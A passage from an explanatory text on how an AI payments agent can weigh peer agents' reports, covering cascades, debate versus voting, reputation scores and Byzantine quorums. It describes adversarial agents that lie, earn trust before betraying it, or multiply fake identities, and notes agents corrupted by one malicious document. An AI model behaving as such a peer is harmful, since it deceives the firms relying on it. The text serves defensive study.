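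The same change also gave weak families more influence, which caused right answers to be overturned elsewhere. Compared with an ordinary vote using log-odds weights, one vote per family lowered overall accuracy by 0.13 and 0.60 points on two datasets and raised it by 0.16 on the third. Bugaud then tried a softer correction, which reduces the weight of large families without cutting each to a single vote and favours families with a strong member. This raised accuracy by 0.17 to 0.31 points. A classifier trained on questions with known answers raised it more, by 0.6 to 2.5 points, by learning when to prefer an answer only a minority supported.

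### Auditing the reasons

A vote uses only the agents' final answers. *Auditing Multi-Agent LLM Reasoning Trees Outperforms Majority Vote and LLM-as-Judge* (Yang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that also uses their reasoning. It splits each agent's reasoning into steps and merges the steps that match, producing a tree that branches where the reasoning diverges. At each branching point, another model, the auditor, reads the shared steps and the next few steps on each branch, then picks the branch with the better support. Yang and colleagues trained the auditor on problems with known answers so that it wouldn't simply favour the more popular branch.

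Across four ways of organising the agents and four sets of questions, the auditor scored about 3.2 points higher on average than a majority vote. When the majority was wrong but some agent was right, it chose the right answer 65% of the time on school mathematics problems and 82% of the time on harder competition problems. It also rejected 2.7% of correct majorities on the school problems. At the rates for school problems, auditing gains more correct answers than it loses as long as there are fewer than 24 correct majorities for every case in which only a minority is right.

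The models were small (3 to 8 billion parameters), and the stronger ones benefited less. Auditing raised the strongest model's score on the school problems by only 0.4 to 0.7 points. Yang and colleagues note that the method can't help if every agent follows the same wrong reasoning, because the tree then has no branch where the auditor could find the error.

For a question of fact, the equivalent of auditing the reasoning is to ask each peer for its source. Suppose the three peers who confirmed the supplier's new account had all read the letter announcing it, and the two who denied it were both reporting one call to the phone number in the contract, in which the supplier said it knew of no change. The letter has a likelihood ratio of about 1, since a thief would send one too, and the supplier's denial has a ratio of about 0.1. Treating the answers as five independent votes from peers with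 80% accuracy would raise the probability that the change is genuine from 90% to 97%, but counting each source once lowers it to about 47%.

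## Asking peers separately or letting them confer

The calculations so far assume that each peer answers without seeing the others' answers. Peers that never communicate can still make the same mistakes, but communicating can cause more of them. If the payments agent posts its question in a shared channel, later peers will read the earlier answers before replying, so five matching answers may be much weaker evidence than five given privately.

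### How a cascade starts

In a cascade, agents copy earlier answers one after another, so later agreement adds no evidence. The economists Sushil Bikhchandani, David Hirshleifer and Ivo Welch published the standard model in 1992. In their model, agents take turns answering a yes-or-no question. Each agent has one private piece of evidence, which points to the right answer with probability *p*, above one half. Each also sees the earlier answers, but not the evidence behind them. Each agent gives the answer it thinks more probable, and tosses a coin if both seem equally probable.

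Suppose *p* is 0.8 and the prior odds are even. Each piece of evidence then multiplies or divides the odds by 4. The table shows what happens if the first two agents say yes.

| Agent | Answers heard | Odds of "yes" if own evidence says yes | Odds of "yes" if own evidence says no | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | none | 4 to 1 | 1 to 4 | follows its evidence |
| Second | yes | 16 to 1 | 1 to 1 | yes, or a coin toss |
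| Third | yes, yes | 24 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | yes either way |
| Fourth | yes, yes, yes | 24 to 1 | 1.5 to 1 | yes either way |

The second agent's yes is weaker evidence than the first's, because it may have come from the coin. The second agent says yes with probability 0.9 if the claim is true (0.8 plus half of 0.2) and 0.6 if it is false (0.2 plus half of 0.8). The likelihood ratio is therefore 1.5, and the two answers together give odds of 6 to 1 that the claim is true. A third agent whose own evidence is against the claim divides these odds by 4 and still finds the claim more likely to be true than false. The fourth agent can work out that the third would have said yes whatever its evidence was, so the third answer has a likelihood ratio of 1. The fourth agent and everyone after it are therefore in the same position as the third.

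Better evidence does not prevent this. With contrary evidence, the third agent's odds are (1 + *p*)/(2 − *p*), which exceeds 1 whenever *p* is above one half.

In this example, a hundred yeses in a row justify only 86% confidence, or odds of 6 to 1, that yes is correct. If the first two agents disagree, their evidence cancels out and the third is in the same position as the first, but more than 99% of groups are in a cascade by the sixth agent. One cascade in seven settles on the wrong answer, so a group that answers in turn is right about 86% of the time, however large it grows. A majority of nine such peers asked separately is right 98.0% of the time.

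Each of these agents is right to give the answer most likely to be correct, but doing so hides evidence that later agents could have used.

A strong prior makes the problem worse. If the peers share the payments agent's prior of 0.9, the odds start at 9 to 1. Evidence against the change of bank lowers them only to 2.25 to 1, so even the first peer will say yes. Every peer could then confirm the change when all their evidence was against it. This is another reason for the payments agent to ask peers for their evidence as well as their answers.

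An agent that understands how a cascade forms can also break one easily. If someone calls the supplier and the supplier does not confirm the change, the odds fall from 6:1 to about 0.6:1. An agent that mistook the hundred answers for independent evidence would barely change its odds after the call.

In the July 2026 incident involving Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, agents cited what their peers were doing as a reason to continue. If each agent continues because the others are continuing, the number of agents continuing isn't evidence that they should.

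### Counting one report several times

A related error occurs when peers pass on the same report. Suppose the purchasing agent has one piece of evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4 and mentions it to the treasury agent and the logistics agent. If all three then report the change of bank and the payments agent counts each report as separate evidence, it moves from even odds to 98.5% sure, when it should be 80% sure.

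Further conversation makes the error worse. If the payments agent says it is 98.5% sure, the purchasing agent may take this as confirming its own report and become more confident, although there is no new evidence. Language models seem prone to this kind of mistake, because repeated text strongly swayed them in Hu and Qu's tests.

Agents can fix this by passing on their evidence with a record of where it came from. Each message lists the original observations behind it, and each observation has an identifier that records who looked, what they looked at and when. The receiver merges the lists, deletes duplicates and applies one likelihood ratio to each observation that remains. If the treasury agent's list contains only the supplier's letter, and the logistics agent's list contains the same letter and a call to the supplier's warehouse, the merged list has two items instead of three. The receiver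 can't merge a bare statement that a peer is "90% sure" this way, because the statement doesn't show how much of that confidence came from evidence the receiver already has.

These records also prevent the cascade in the 1992 model. If every agent adds its own evidence to the list, the fourth agent can weigh the first three agents' evidence as well as their answers. But each identifier has to refer to the true origin of the evidence, or two letters from the same forger would appear on the list as two observations.

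### Music Lab with language models

The original Music Lab experiment, which Matthew Salganik, Peter Dodds and Duncan Watts published in 2006, tested how people follow a crowd. Participants in several separate online markets chose among 48 unfamiliar songs. In most markets, they could see how often earlier participants had downloaded each song. Different songs became hits in different markets, and success was more unequal than in a market without download counts.

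*LLM Multi-Agent Systems Are Vulnerable to Herding and Runaway Cascades* (Hashemi, Ji and colleagues, 2026) repeated the design in October 2026 with 13 language models and 168,480 agents. Each agent received a persona with an age, a country and favourite genres. It saw the titles of 48 newly generated songs, chose four, read their lyrics and decided whether to recommend each one. Every recommendation raised the song's count by one before the next agent's turn.

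For each model, the researchers ran one independent world of 1,440 agents who saw no counts. They also ran eight worlds of 720 agents with "weak influence", where agents saw the counts but the titles were in random order, and eight with "strong influence", where the most recommended songs came first. They measured how far each influenced world departed from the independent one with the Kullback–Leibler divergence:

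*D* = Σ *p*(*i*) log( *p*(*i*) / *q*(*i*) )

Here *p*(*i*) is song *i*'s share of recommendations in the influenced world and *q*(*i*) is its share in the independent world. The divergence is zero if the shares are identical.

On average, the models' divergence was about nine times the human figure under weak influence and four times under strong influence. The average difference in a song's share between two parallel worlds was also higher than the human figure, more than twice as high for models that do not reason before answering but only modestly higher for reasoning models. For all 13 models under strong influence, the first 30 agents' recommendations predicted a song's later popularity better than its popularity in the independent world did.

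To test for self-correction, Hashemi and colleagues split each world's recommendations into an earlier and a later half and compared both with the independent ranking. In the human data, the later half was closer to that ranking in 15 of 16 worlds. Under strong influence, for example, the average correlation rose from 0.575 to 0.660. The models showed no consistent movement in either direction, and their average change under strong influence was close to zero. The models might have self-corrected in longer runs.

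The comparison with humans is rough, because people listened to music and downloaded it while the models read lyrics and made recommendations. There is also no correct song to recommend, so recommending a popular one is not an error in the way that accepting a false account number is. More capable models followed the crowd less, and GPT-5 came close to the human level of divergence under strong influence. But cascades among less susceptible models still did not reliably correct themselves.

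Part of the effect comes from agents choosing which songs to examine. A song that no agent selects can't gain a recommendation, however good its lyrics are. When agents could examine 12 songs instead of four, the runaway effects shrank, though the main differences between models remained. Agents deciding which payment requests to check could have the same problem if each looked mainly at requests that others had already flagged.

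### Network shape and the weight of one's own view

Agents don't all have to hear one another. Han, Tan and colleagues (2026), in *Conformity Dynamics in LLM Multi-Agent Systems*, a study from January 2026, varied who hears whom in groups of seven. The agents judged 448 claims that the fact-checking site Snopes had examined in early 2025. Each gave a verdict *y* (0 for true, 1 for false) and a confidence *p*, and code then combined these with its neighbours' verdicts:

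*s*ᵢ = [ *αp*ᵢ*y*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ*y*ⱼ ] / [ *αp*ᵢ + (1 − *α*) Σ *p*ⱼ ]

The sums run over the agent's neighbours, and the new verdict is "false" if *s*ᵢ is at least 0.5. The setting *α* determines how much the agent's own view counts. When *α* is 0.5, the agent's view counts as much as that of one equally confident neighbour, and when *α* is 0.75, it counts three times as much.

Accuracy was usually highest at *α* = 0.75. When all seven GPT-4o agents heard one another, the group was right 74% of the time at *α* = 0, 85% at 0.75 and 80% at 1. A possible explanation from the cascade model is that an agent that gives its own evidence extra weight may be wrong more often itself, but its answer gives the others more information.

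Agents in denser networks agreed sooner. With *α* at 0.75, going from two neighbours to six cut the average time to unanimity from 5.1 rounds to 3.4 for GPT-4o and raised accuracy from 79% to 85%. But Han and colleagues also found that dense networks produced more wrong verdicts held with high confidence, especially when agents gave little weight to their own views.

In a different arrangement, agents reported to a central hub that decided for the group. Accuracy depended mostly on the hub. A GPT-4o hub was right 82% of the time, while a weaker GPT-3.5 hub was right 77% of the time, even though half the agents reporting to it ran GPT-4o. Hubs also agreed more often with agents running the same model as they did.

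Small differences in these results may be due to chance, since the standard errors reach nearly nine percentage points. Agents are not truly independent even at *α* = 1, because they still read their neighbours' messages before giving a verdict. None of the three models is recent.

### Discussion against a plain vote

Discussion, unlike a vote, lets peers combine what they know. Suppose one peer knows that the letter announcing the new account is dated 3 June, and another knows that the person who signed it left the supplier in May. Neither fact is suspicious alone, so both peers vote yes. If they tell each other these facts, they will realise that the letter is probably a forgery. The hidden-profile groups described earlier usually failed to share facts in this way.

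In *Debate or Vote*, Choi, Zhu and Li (2025) tested whether discussion helps in practice. Five copies of a small model answered questions from seven benchmarks, read one another's answers and revised their own over several rounds. The researchers compared a vote on the final answers with a vote on the first ones.

| Model | One agent | Vote on first answers | Vote after two rounds | Vote after five rounds |
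|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.1% | 76.9% | 73.8% | 70.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 62.0% | 72.4% | 69.3% | 67.6% |

Simple arithmetic questions account for Qwen's whole gap between the first vote and the vote after two rounds of discussion. On these questions, the first vote was right 99% of the time and the later vote 76%. Across the other six benchmarks, the two were almost equal, at 73.2% and 73.4%. Without the arithmetic questions, Llama's first vote is still about 2.5 points more accurate than its vote after discussion.

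Choi and colleagues explain the result with a model in which debate leaves each agent's expected accuracy unchanged. An agent's belief works like an urn of coloured balls, with one colour for each possible answer. The agent answers by drawing a ball at random and putting it back. After each round, it adds a ball of the matching colour for each answer it heard and one for its own.

Suppose five agents each start with three balls for the right answer and two for a wrong one, so each is right 60% of the time. On average, three of the five answers will be right, so each agent adds three right balls and two wrong ones. It then has six right balls out of ten, which is still 60%. In any one debate, four right answers would raise the figure to 70% and two would lower it to 50%, but the gains and losses balance out. A quantity like this, whose expected next value equals its present value, is called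 a martingale.

The vote can still get worse even if the average agent does not. After the first exchange, the five agents hold identical urns and are more likely to be wrong together. In this example, the majority is right 68.3% of the time on the first answers but only 66.7% after one exchange. The agents also repeat the double-counting error by treating one another's answers as new evidence in every round, so their beliefs become harder to change without becoming more accurate.

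The theorem requires an agent's chance of being right to equal the average chance among the agents it hears. The model also assumes that a right answer is no more persuasive than a wrong one, so it can't be used to determine whether agents who recognise good arguments would benefit from hearing them. *Efficient Multi-Agent Reasoning via Confidence-Guided Adaptive Debate* (2026) discusses this theorem alongside one by Hu and colleagues with a more favourable assumption. In Hu and colleagues' theorem, an answer that fits the truth well raises the group's expected accuracy in the next round, and under further conditions debate beats the first vote.

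Which assumption fits seems to depend on the model. Zhao, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *When Debate Helps*, found no steady improvement during debate with Qwen2.5-3B, but a lasting gain over the vote with the newer Qwen3-4B. They divide the effect of discussion into three parts:

gain over the vote = (right answers recovered from a minority) + (right answers nobody gave at first) − (right majorities lost)

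Suppose the first vote is right on 80% of questions, and on another 12% someone has the right answer but loses the vote. If discussion corrects a third of those losses, it gains 4 points. Assuming it produces no right answers that nobody had at first, it improves overall accuracy only if it turns fewer than one in twenty of the right majorities wrong.

With 20 answers allowed per question, debate among Qwen3-4B agents averaged 74.8% accuracy across eight sets of questions, and voting on separate answers averaged 71.6%. Most of that difference came from 60 questions on moral disputes, where debate scored 50% and voting 30%. On the other seven sets, debate led by less than a point on average.

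Debate and voting should be compared using the same number of answers, because a debate generates extra answers that a vote could also have used. *Beyond Symmetric Agents* (Ferreira, Liu and Zheng, 2026) compared three agents debating for three rounds with a vote on nine separate answers, using 23 small open-weight models. Debate beat a single agent on three of the four automatically scored tasks, but it tied with the vote on three and lost to it by 2.3 points on the fourth. It also used 3.4 times as many tokens, since agents had to reread one another's messages. Nearly all of debate's benefit came from the first exchange. The paper also found that long transcripts had silently overflowed the models' context windows. Fixing this turned a deficit of 1.8 points into a tie, so earlier studies may have understated debate's performance.

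Some of the waste comes from agents discarding right answers they already have. In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) studied groups of ten small models. In the worst case, the group had a right answer but the final vote missed it on 32.3% of problems. Having each agent reconsider its own answer alone was at least as accurate as conferring and used less than half as many tokens.

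A broader study, *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Pitre, Hou and colleagues, 2026), found more benefit from discussion. It tracked how the majority changed during debates on six sets of questions. About 39% of runs began with a correct majority, and 56% ended with a correct answer. Discussion corrected about a third of the wrong majorities and overturned about a tenth of the correct ones. Much of the gain came from medical questions, and on ethical questions discussion did more harm than good. Initially correct minorities failed to win over the group more than twice as often as they succeeded. The study did not compare these gains with those from a vote with the same budget.

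Giving the agents better evidence produced the largest improvement. On two sets of questions that require combining facts, letting the agents retrieve documents cut the failure rate from 74.6% to 36.4%, while increasing the group from three agents to seven made no significant difference.

Another approach is to make right answers more influential. Zhu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying Multi-Agent Debate*, started debates with more varied answers, and trained agents to state their confidence accurately and consider their peers' confidence. They report that these methods beat both ordinary debate and a majority vote on six benchmarks. The training probably matters, because Pitre and colleagues found that ordinary agents became more confident during debate even when they were wrong.

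The payments agent can combine voting with discussion by first collecting each peer's answer and evidence separately, then letting the peers talk. It should update its odds if the discussion turns up a new fact, such as the signatory's departure, but not if the discussion only changes a 3–2 split into a 5–0 agreement.

### Corrections that arrive late

A group can also include a verifier that looks up the truth and corrects the others. But the lookup takes time, and by the time the correction arrives the agents may have changed their minds. Itkin (2026), in *Delayed Verification in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, a paper from June that Itkin revised in September, models what happens next. In its simplest form, the error *e* in a group's belief follows the rule:

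*e*ₜ₊₁ = *a* *e*ₜ − *β* *e*ₜ₋δ

Here *a* is the share of the error that would remain after a round of ordinary discussion, *β* is the strength of the correction, and δ is its delay in rounds. The verifier responds to the error as it was δ rounds ago.

Suppose the agents are estimating a number, their first estimate is 10 too high, and discussion alone doesn't change it (*a* = 1). A verifier that corrects the full error without delay fixes the estimate in one round. With a delay of two rounds, the same correction produces errors of 10, 0, −10, −20, −20, −10, 10, 30 and 40. The estimate is right after one round, but the verifier is still responding to old errors and pushes it past the true value. If the delayed verifier corrects only 30% of the error it sees, the estimate overshoots slightly and then settles.

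When *a* is close to 1, beliefs settle only if *β* is below 2 sin(π/(4δ + 2)). This limit is 2 with no delay, 0.62 with a delay of two rounds and 0.28 with a delay of five. A slow verifier therefore has to make weaker corrections, which leave a larger permanent error if a faulty agent keeps pushing the group the wrong way.

The mathematics is exact for this model, but there is limited evidence that language models behave this way. In one experiment, outside code calculated a delayed correction, which agents were instructed to follow. With a five-round delay, the estimates swung to both sides of the right number in 58% to 100% of runs, depending on the model, compared with at most 4% without a delay. This shows that agents can pass on an oscillation built in by the experimenter. In a more natural test with 400 factual questions and a language model as the verifier, Itkin found no clear change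 in how often agents were right, and so many agents declined to answer that the effect on oscillation remained unknown.

The payments agent is choosing between two accounts, so it can't overshoot the way a number can, but a late correction could still reverse its choice. Suppose the agent has already gone back to the supplier's old account when it receives a delayed warning that "the account you are using is wrong". If it applies the warning to its current choice, it will switch back to the thief's account. The verifier can prevent this by naming the account number it checked.

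## Unreliable and lying peers

So far the payments agent's peers have been honest, if sometimes mistaken. Real peers may also be careless, and some may lie. To protect itself, the agent can keep a track record of how often each source's claims later proved right or wrong, and rely on sources with good records. It can also require a quorum, which is more matching answers than the liars could supply on their own. Track records take time to build, while a quorum can work on the first day if the agent has enough peers and there is some limit on how many of them lie.

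### Scoring a track record

A common scoring formula comes from online marketplaces, where buyers must decide whether to trust sellers they have never met. If a peer has made *r* right claims and *s* wrong ones, Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, estimate the chance that its next claim is right as:

(*r* + 1) / (*r* + *s* + 2)

A purchasing agent with seven right claims and one wrong one scores 8/10, or 0.8, because the formula adds one imaginary right claim and one imaginary wrong one. The same adjustment kept a perfect record from getting infinite weight in a vote. The formula also follows from Bayes' theorem if every accuracy from 0 to 1 is equally likely at the start. Updating on the agent's record then gives a beta distribution, and the score is its mean.

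The score doesn't show how much evidence is behind it. A peer with 79 right claims and 19 wrong ones also scores 0.8, but the standard deviation of the estimate is 0.04 instead of 0.12, so the agent should store both counts. If the agent treats the score as the probability that a peer's next claim is true, and its accept line is 0.98, it can pay on a peer's word alone only after 49 right claims without a mistake.

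Peers can pool their records by adding their counts, as long as nobody counts the same claim twice. Jøsang and Ismail also discount second-hand reports according to the reporter's own record. Suppose the treasury agent has been right eight times out of eight and reports that the purchasing agent was right eight times and wrong twice. Under their rule, those ten claims count as only four, 3.2 right and 0.8 wrong. The rule assumes that an agent that does its own work well will also be honest about others, which may not be true of a competitor.

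Someone also has to find out which claims were right. In Anthropic's scout task, honest scouts soon contradicted the liar. But a company may not learn that a bank account was false until the real supplier complains weeks later, and the thief's record looks clean until then.

### Peers that change

The beta formula treats a peer's accuracy as fixed, as ElSalamouny (2009) points out. Accuracy can change when a peer's owner updates its software or when the peer decides to start lying. The usual remedy is to let old evidence fade. Before adding each new result, the agent multiplies both of its running totals by a forgetting factor *λ* between 0 and 1:

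*r*_new = *λr*_old + 1 if the claim was right

*s*_new = *λs*_old + 1 if the claim was wrong

The other total only shrinks. At *λ* = 1 the agent forgets nothing, and at *λ* = 0 it remembers only the latest claim.

Suppose a peer is right 100 times and then starts getting everything wrong. If the agent forgets nothing, the peer's score is still 0.90 after 10 wrong claims and falls to one half only after 100. With *λ* = 0.9, the score drops below one half after seven wrong claims.

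Forgetting this fast limits how high a peer can score. The total of right claims can never exceed 1/(1 − *λ*), so at *λ* = 0.9 even a peer that is never wrong can't score above 11/12, or about 0.917. A perfect peer can cross the accept line of 0.98 only if *λ* is above about 0.979. An agent that forgets quickly enough to catch a change within a few claims can therefore never trust a peer enough to pay on its word alone.

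*Capability Advertisement as a Market for Lemons* (Mittal, 2026) notes that an agent's owner can replace the underlying model without changing anything other agents see. Mittal proposes that a new model version should expire the old record and trigger fresh tests. This works only if the owner announces the change or somebody detects it.

Some peers build a good record so they can exploit it later. Jøsang and Ismail describe three men who tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, earned through honest sales and by praising each other. The buyer became suspicious just before paying. Forgetting old ratings would not have helped this buyer, because the sellers' records were good right up to the fraud.

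Weighting each claim by the money at stake makes this strategy harder. Suppose a thief's agent makes 40 right claims about $100 invoices and then sends new bank details for a $10,000 one. If every claim counts equally, the agent scores 0.976. If each claim counts in proportion to its value, with a $10,000 claim counting as one, the 40 small claims add up to 0.4 and the agent scores only 0.58. The thief would have to handle many large payments honestly before stealing one. Some thefts would still be worth the wait, so the random checks described earlier remain useful even for peers with excellent records.

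### Newcomers and new names

A peer with no record scores 0.5, the same as one with 50 right claims and 50 wrong ones. That score is well inside the range where checking is worthwhile, so the payments agent would check a newcomer's claims and build a record from the results.

It can also test newcomers on questions it already knows the answer to, such as the account number of a supplier it paid last week. Mittal recommends such challenges, but they expose incompetent agents better than dishonest ones, since an agent that plans to lie later can answer a test question truthfully.

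An agent with a bad record can get the newcomer's score by changing its name. If it has made 10 right claims and 15 wrong ones, its score is 0.41, and returning as a stranger raises that to 0.5. The payments agent could start strangers at 0.9 because 90% of requests to change bank details are genuine. That would help honest newcomers, but every peer with a score below 0.9 would then gain from a new name.

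The solution is to make names expensive to replace. A company could require a deposit that the owner of a dishonest agent forfeits, or attach the agent's record to the firm that signed the contract instead of to the software. Both measures make it harder for small, honest firms to get started.

### Teaching models to use a peer's history

Ordinary code can calculate these scores, but many agents are language models that are just given their peers' past answers. *Epistemic Context Learning* (Zhou, Song and colleagues, January 2026) found that small models make little use of this history.

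The researchers gave each model two peers, one that had answered five earlier questions correctly and one that had got all five wrong. The reliable peer was also right about the current question, so a model that copied it every time would have scored 100%. The researchers trained the models by reinforcement learning, rewarding right answers. After training, Qwen 2.5-3B scored 73.0% on mathematics problems when it saw only the peers' answers and 86.5% when it also saw their reasoning.

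At test time, the researchers made the peer with the good record answer the current question wrongly and the peer with the bad record answer it correctly. A model that relied on the records would have failed almost every time, but Qwen scored 62.2% with answers only and 81.1% with reasoning. When both peers were wrong, its scores fell to 5.4% and 48.7%, below the 64.9% scored by the same model trained without peers. Qwen evidently depended on its peers but chose between them mainly by how plausible their current answers looked.

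When a model can see its peers' reasoning, judging that reasoning directly may be sensible, and a model that does this well should still perform well after the swap. When it sees only their answers, it has much less to judge, and ignoring the peers' history is harder to justify.

Zhou and colleagues then split the task into two stages. In the first, the model writes a profile of each peer from the history alone, so it can't judge them by how convincing they sound now. In the second, it sees the profiles, the new question and the peers' answers, but not the history. One version of the training also rewards the model in the first stage for naming the most reliable peer. That raised Qwen's score on the mathematics problems from 86.5% to 100% when it could see the peers' reasoning. Adding the same reward without splitting the task lowered the score to 75.7%, because the model learned to guess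 the reliable peer from the current answers.

The main tests used four peers and harder questions. In the adversarial version, one peer always gave the right answer and the other three gave wrong answers supported by subtly faulty reasoning. The table shows accuracy on 90 questions from a broad knowledge test when models saw only the peers' current answers. Qwen had the two-stage training (without the reward for naming a peer), while the other models only followed the two-stage instructions.

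| Model | No history | With peer profiles | With profiles, trusted peer turns wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 3-4B | 70.0% | 85.6% | 62.2% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 83.3% | 92.2% | 52.2% |
| GPT-5-mini | 84.4% | 85.6% | 81.1% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 84.4% | 96.7% | 46.7% |

Zhou and colleagues take the last column as proof that the models use the profiles. It also shows how much a trusted peer can gain by betraying the models. Gemini gained 12 points from knowing its peers' history but lost 50 when the best of them started giving wrong answers.

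Gemini trusted that peer more than the peer's record justified. Five right answers out of five give a beta score of 6/7, or 0.857, which is nearly the same as the 85.6% of these questions that Gemini got right working alone. The record was therefore no reason for Gemini to prefer the peer's answer when the two disagreed.

Showing Gemini its own separate answer in the second stage raised its accuracy from 35% to 55% on 40 difficult science questions where every peer was wrong. Without any history, it scored 72.5%.

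The gains were also smaller in more natural groups of four different models all trying to answer correctly. GPT-5.2, for example, scored 85.6% without the history and 83.3% or 86.7% with it, depending on the type of profile. These differences amount to one or two questions.

The histories in these tests include the peers' past answers but not which were right, so the model has to judge them itself. On the difficult science questions, the two smallest models identified the reliable peer only 40% to 53% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. A payments agent can't use general knowledge to check old claims about account numbers, so its company needs to record whether each claim turned out to be right.

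### Chains of delegation

A peer may have got its claim from another agent, which got it from a third. If the agents' errors are independent and any single error spoils the result, the chance that the final answer is right is the product of each agent's chance of being right. In Mittal's example, three agents that are each right 85% of the time produce a right final answer only about 61% of the time. With five agents that are each right 55% of the time, the final answer is right about 5% of the time.

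Mittal argues that open networks of agents will drift towards low reliability for the same reason the economist George Akerlof gave in 1970 for the poor quality of used cars. Buyers who can't tell a good car from a bad one will pay only an average price, so owners of good cars stop selling. Similarly, today's agent directories list only whether an agent has a skill, so an unreliable agent can advertise the same skill as a reliable one. The reliable agent's owner pays for better models and testing but gets no more work or money in return, and eventually stops paying for them.

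On this account, tests, independent audits and reputation should ensure that agents lose more than they gain from false advertising. In Mittal's simulation, agents stop overclaiming at exactly the point where they would lose more by keeping up the claim than they would gain from it. But the simulation uses assumed reliabilities and contains no language models, so it illustrates the theory without testing it.

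Using the simulation's figures for good and bad agents, choosing better agents would improve accuracy more than adding checks. Suppose a check at each step catches half the errors, and all of those are corrected. A chain of five agents that are each right 55% of the time would be right 5% of the time without checks and 28% with them. If each agent were right 92% of the time, the chain would be right 66% of the time without checks and 82% with them.

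Correlated errors do less damage in a chain than in a vote. If the three agents, each 85% accurate, all failed on exactly the same inputs, the chain would be right 85% of the time.

The payments agent doesn't need to trace every chain to use this. Its record of the purchasing agent's claims already includes mistakes that began earlier in the chain, so multiplying by the other agents' error rates would count those mistakes twice. But the record no longer predicts the purchasing agent's accuracy well if that agent changes its sources.

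### Why *f* + 1 matching answers include an honest one

A quorum protects an agent even against Byzantine peers, which may behave in any way, including telling different peers different things. The agent doesn't need to rely on its peers' past behaviour. It only has to assume that at most *f* of them are Byzantine.

Suppose the payments agent has seven peers, and at most two of them lie. If two peers confirm the supplier's new account, that guarantees nothing, since both could be lying. Once a third peer confirms it, at least one of the three must be honest and believe the account is genuine. In general, if at most *f* peers lie and *f* + 1 peers give the same answer, at least one of them is honest.

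The honest peers must also be able to fill the quorum on their own, since the liars may refuse to answer or contradict a true claim. That takes at least *f* + 1 honest peers, so at least 2*f* + 1 peers in all. With two liars the minimum is five, and the payments agent has seven.

An honest peer can still be wrong, so the guarantee is weaker than it sounds. Suppose the two liars confirm every false change of account and deny every true one. The five honest peers answer independently, and each is right 80% of the time.

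| Quorum | Honest peers guaranteed in it | Chance a false claim reaches it | Chance a true claim reaches it |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 of 7 | 1 | 67% | 94% |
| 4 of 7 | 2 | 26% | 74% |
| 5 of 7 | 3 | 6% | 33% |

With a quorum of three, a false claim needs only one mistaken confirmation from an honest peer to get through, and five honest peers will usually make at least one such mistake. Reaching this quorum raises a claim's probability from a prior of 90% to only 92.7%. A confirmation from one peer that the agent knew to be honest would raise it to 97.3%. A quorum of five raises it to 98.1%, just over the accept line, but two-thirds of true claims fail to reach that quorum and need another kind of check.

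If the honest peers have all read the same forged letter, all seven peers may confirm the false account, which would satisfy any quorum the agent could set.

### Why agreement without signatures takes 3*f* + 1 agents

An agent deciding alone can count the answers it receives. The problem is harder when several agents must act on the same answer, because a liar can tell them different things. For example, the payments agent that sends the money and a ledger agent that updates the supplier file must both use the same account. *The Byzantine Generals Problem* (Lamport, Shostak and Pease, 1982) shows how many agents are needed to reach agreement when some of them lie. It describes the problem using generals outside an enemy city who must all attack or all retreat, although some of them are traitors.

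They require two things. All honest agents must act on the same message, and if the sender is honest, that message must be the one it sent. Three agents can't guarantee both if one of them may lie. Consider two cases:

- The purchasing agent is honest and tells both of the others to use the new account. The ledger agent lies to the payments agent, saying it heard "old account".
- The purchasing agent lies. It tells the payments agent "new account" and the ledger agent "old account". The ledger agent truthfully passes on what it heard.

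The payments agent receives the same messages in both cases, so it must do the same thing in both. In the first case the sender is honest, so the payments agent has to use the new account, and it will therefore do so in the second case too. By the same reasoning, the ledger agent will use the old account that the purchasing agent gave it, so the two honest agents end up using different accounts.

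The result extends to larger groups. Suppose some procedure let six agents cope with two liars. Three agents could then run it by each playing the part of two. If one of the three were a liar, it would control only two of the six parts, which the procedure can handle. Three agents could therefore cope with one liar, which is impossible, so no such procedure exists. In general, coping with *f* liars takes at least 3*f* + 1 agents, or seven for two liars.

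With seven agents, at most two of them liars, each agent can wait for five matching statements before it acts. Any two groups of five share at least three members, so at least one honest agent belongs to both, and it tells everyone the same thing. Two agents therefore can't collect five statements each for different accounts. The five honest agents can also provide five matching statements without the liars. With six agents, two groups of four might share only the two liars, while the four honest agents would need a liar's help to form a group of five.

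This overlap prevents conflicting decisions, but it doesn't ensure that the agents decide at all. The full procedure of Lamport and colleagues does both. Each agent passes on what it heard from the sender, then what it heard from the others, and then takes majorities. With seven agents, two of them liars, agreeing on one statement takes 156 messages.

Signatures that nobody can forge remove the limit, so the honest agents can agree no matter how many of the others lie. A liar can no longer misreport what the sender said, and the honest agents can catch a sender that signs two contradictory statements by comparing them.

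Even then, they agree only on what the sender said. Lamport and colleagues point out that a faulty sensor may supply a meaningless reading, and their procedure ensures only that every computer uses the same reading. If the purchasing agent has copied the account number from a forged letter, the agents will agree on the thief's account number, and both the payment and the supplier file will contain it.

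### One party with many agents

This arithmetic depends on *f*, which the payments agent cannot measure. If one thief runs three of the seven peers, a quorum of three can consist entirely of liars. Creating another software agent costs very little, so in an open network the thief could run thirty. Security researchers call this a Sybil attack. Signatures don't prevent it, because each fake agent can have its own valid key. A coalition of separate agents can take control of a jury in much the same way.

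Counting the parties behind the agents is safer than counting the agents. The payments agent could give one vote to each company that has signed a contract, however many agents it runs. It should also account for a single attack that corrupts the agents of several honest parties. If all seven peers run on the same model and read the same document containing malicious instructions, one attacker may make all seven lie at once.

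Track records can make fake identities harder to use. If a peer's vote counted only after 49 right claims, a thief would need to make 147 right claims to fill a quorum of three with fake identities. Weighting the claims by value would make this harder still. But a patient thief could still do it, and agents that share an owner can vouch for one another. Mittal lists both fake identities and such mutual praise among the problems that no known remedy completely solves.

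### Can language models reach agreement?

The classical results assume that honest agents follow the procedure exactly, as ordinary programs do. *Can AI Agents Agree?* (Berdoz, Rugli and Wattenhofer, 2026) tested whether language models can reach agreement by talking. Each agent started with a number between 0 and 50, and the group had up to 50 rounds to settle on one of the starting numbers. It didn't matter which number they chose.

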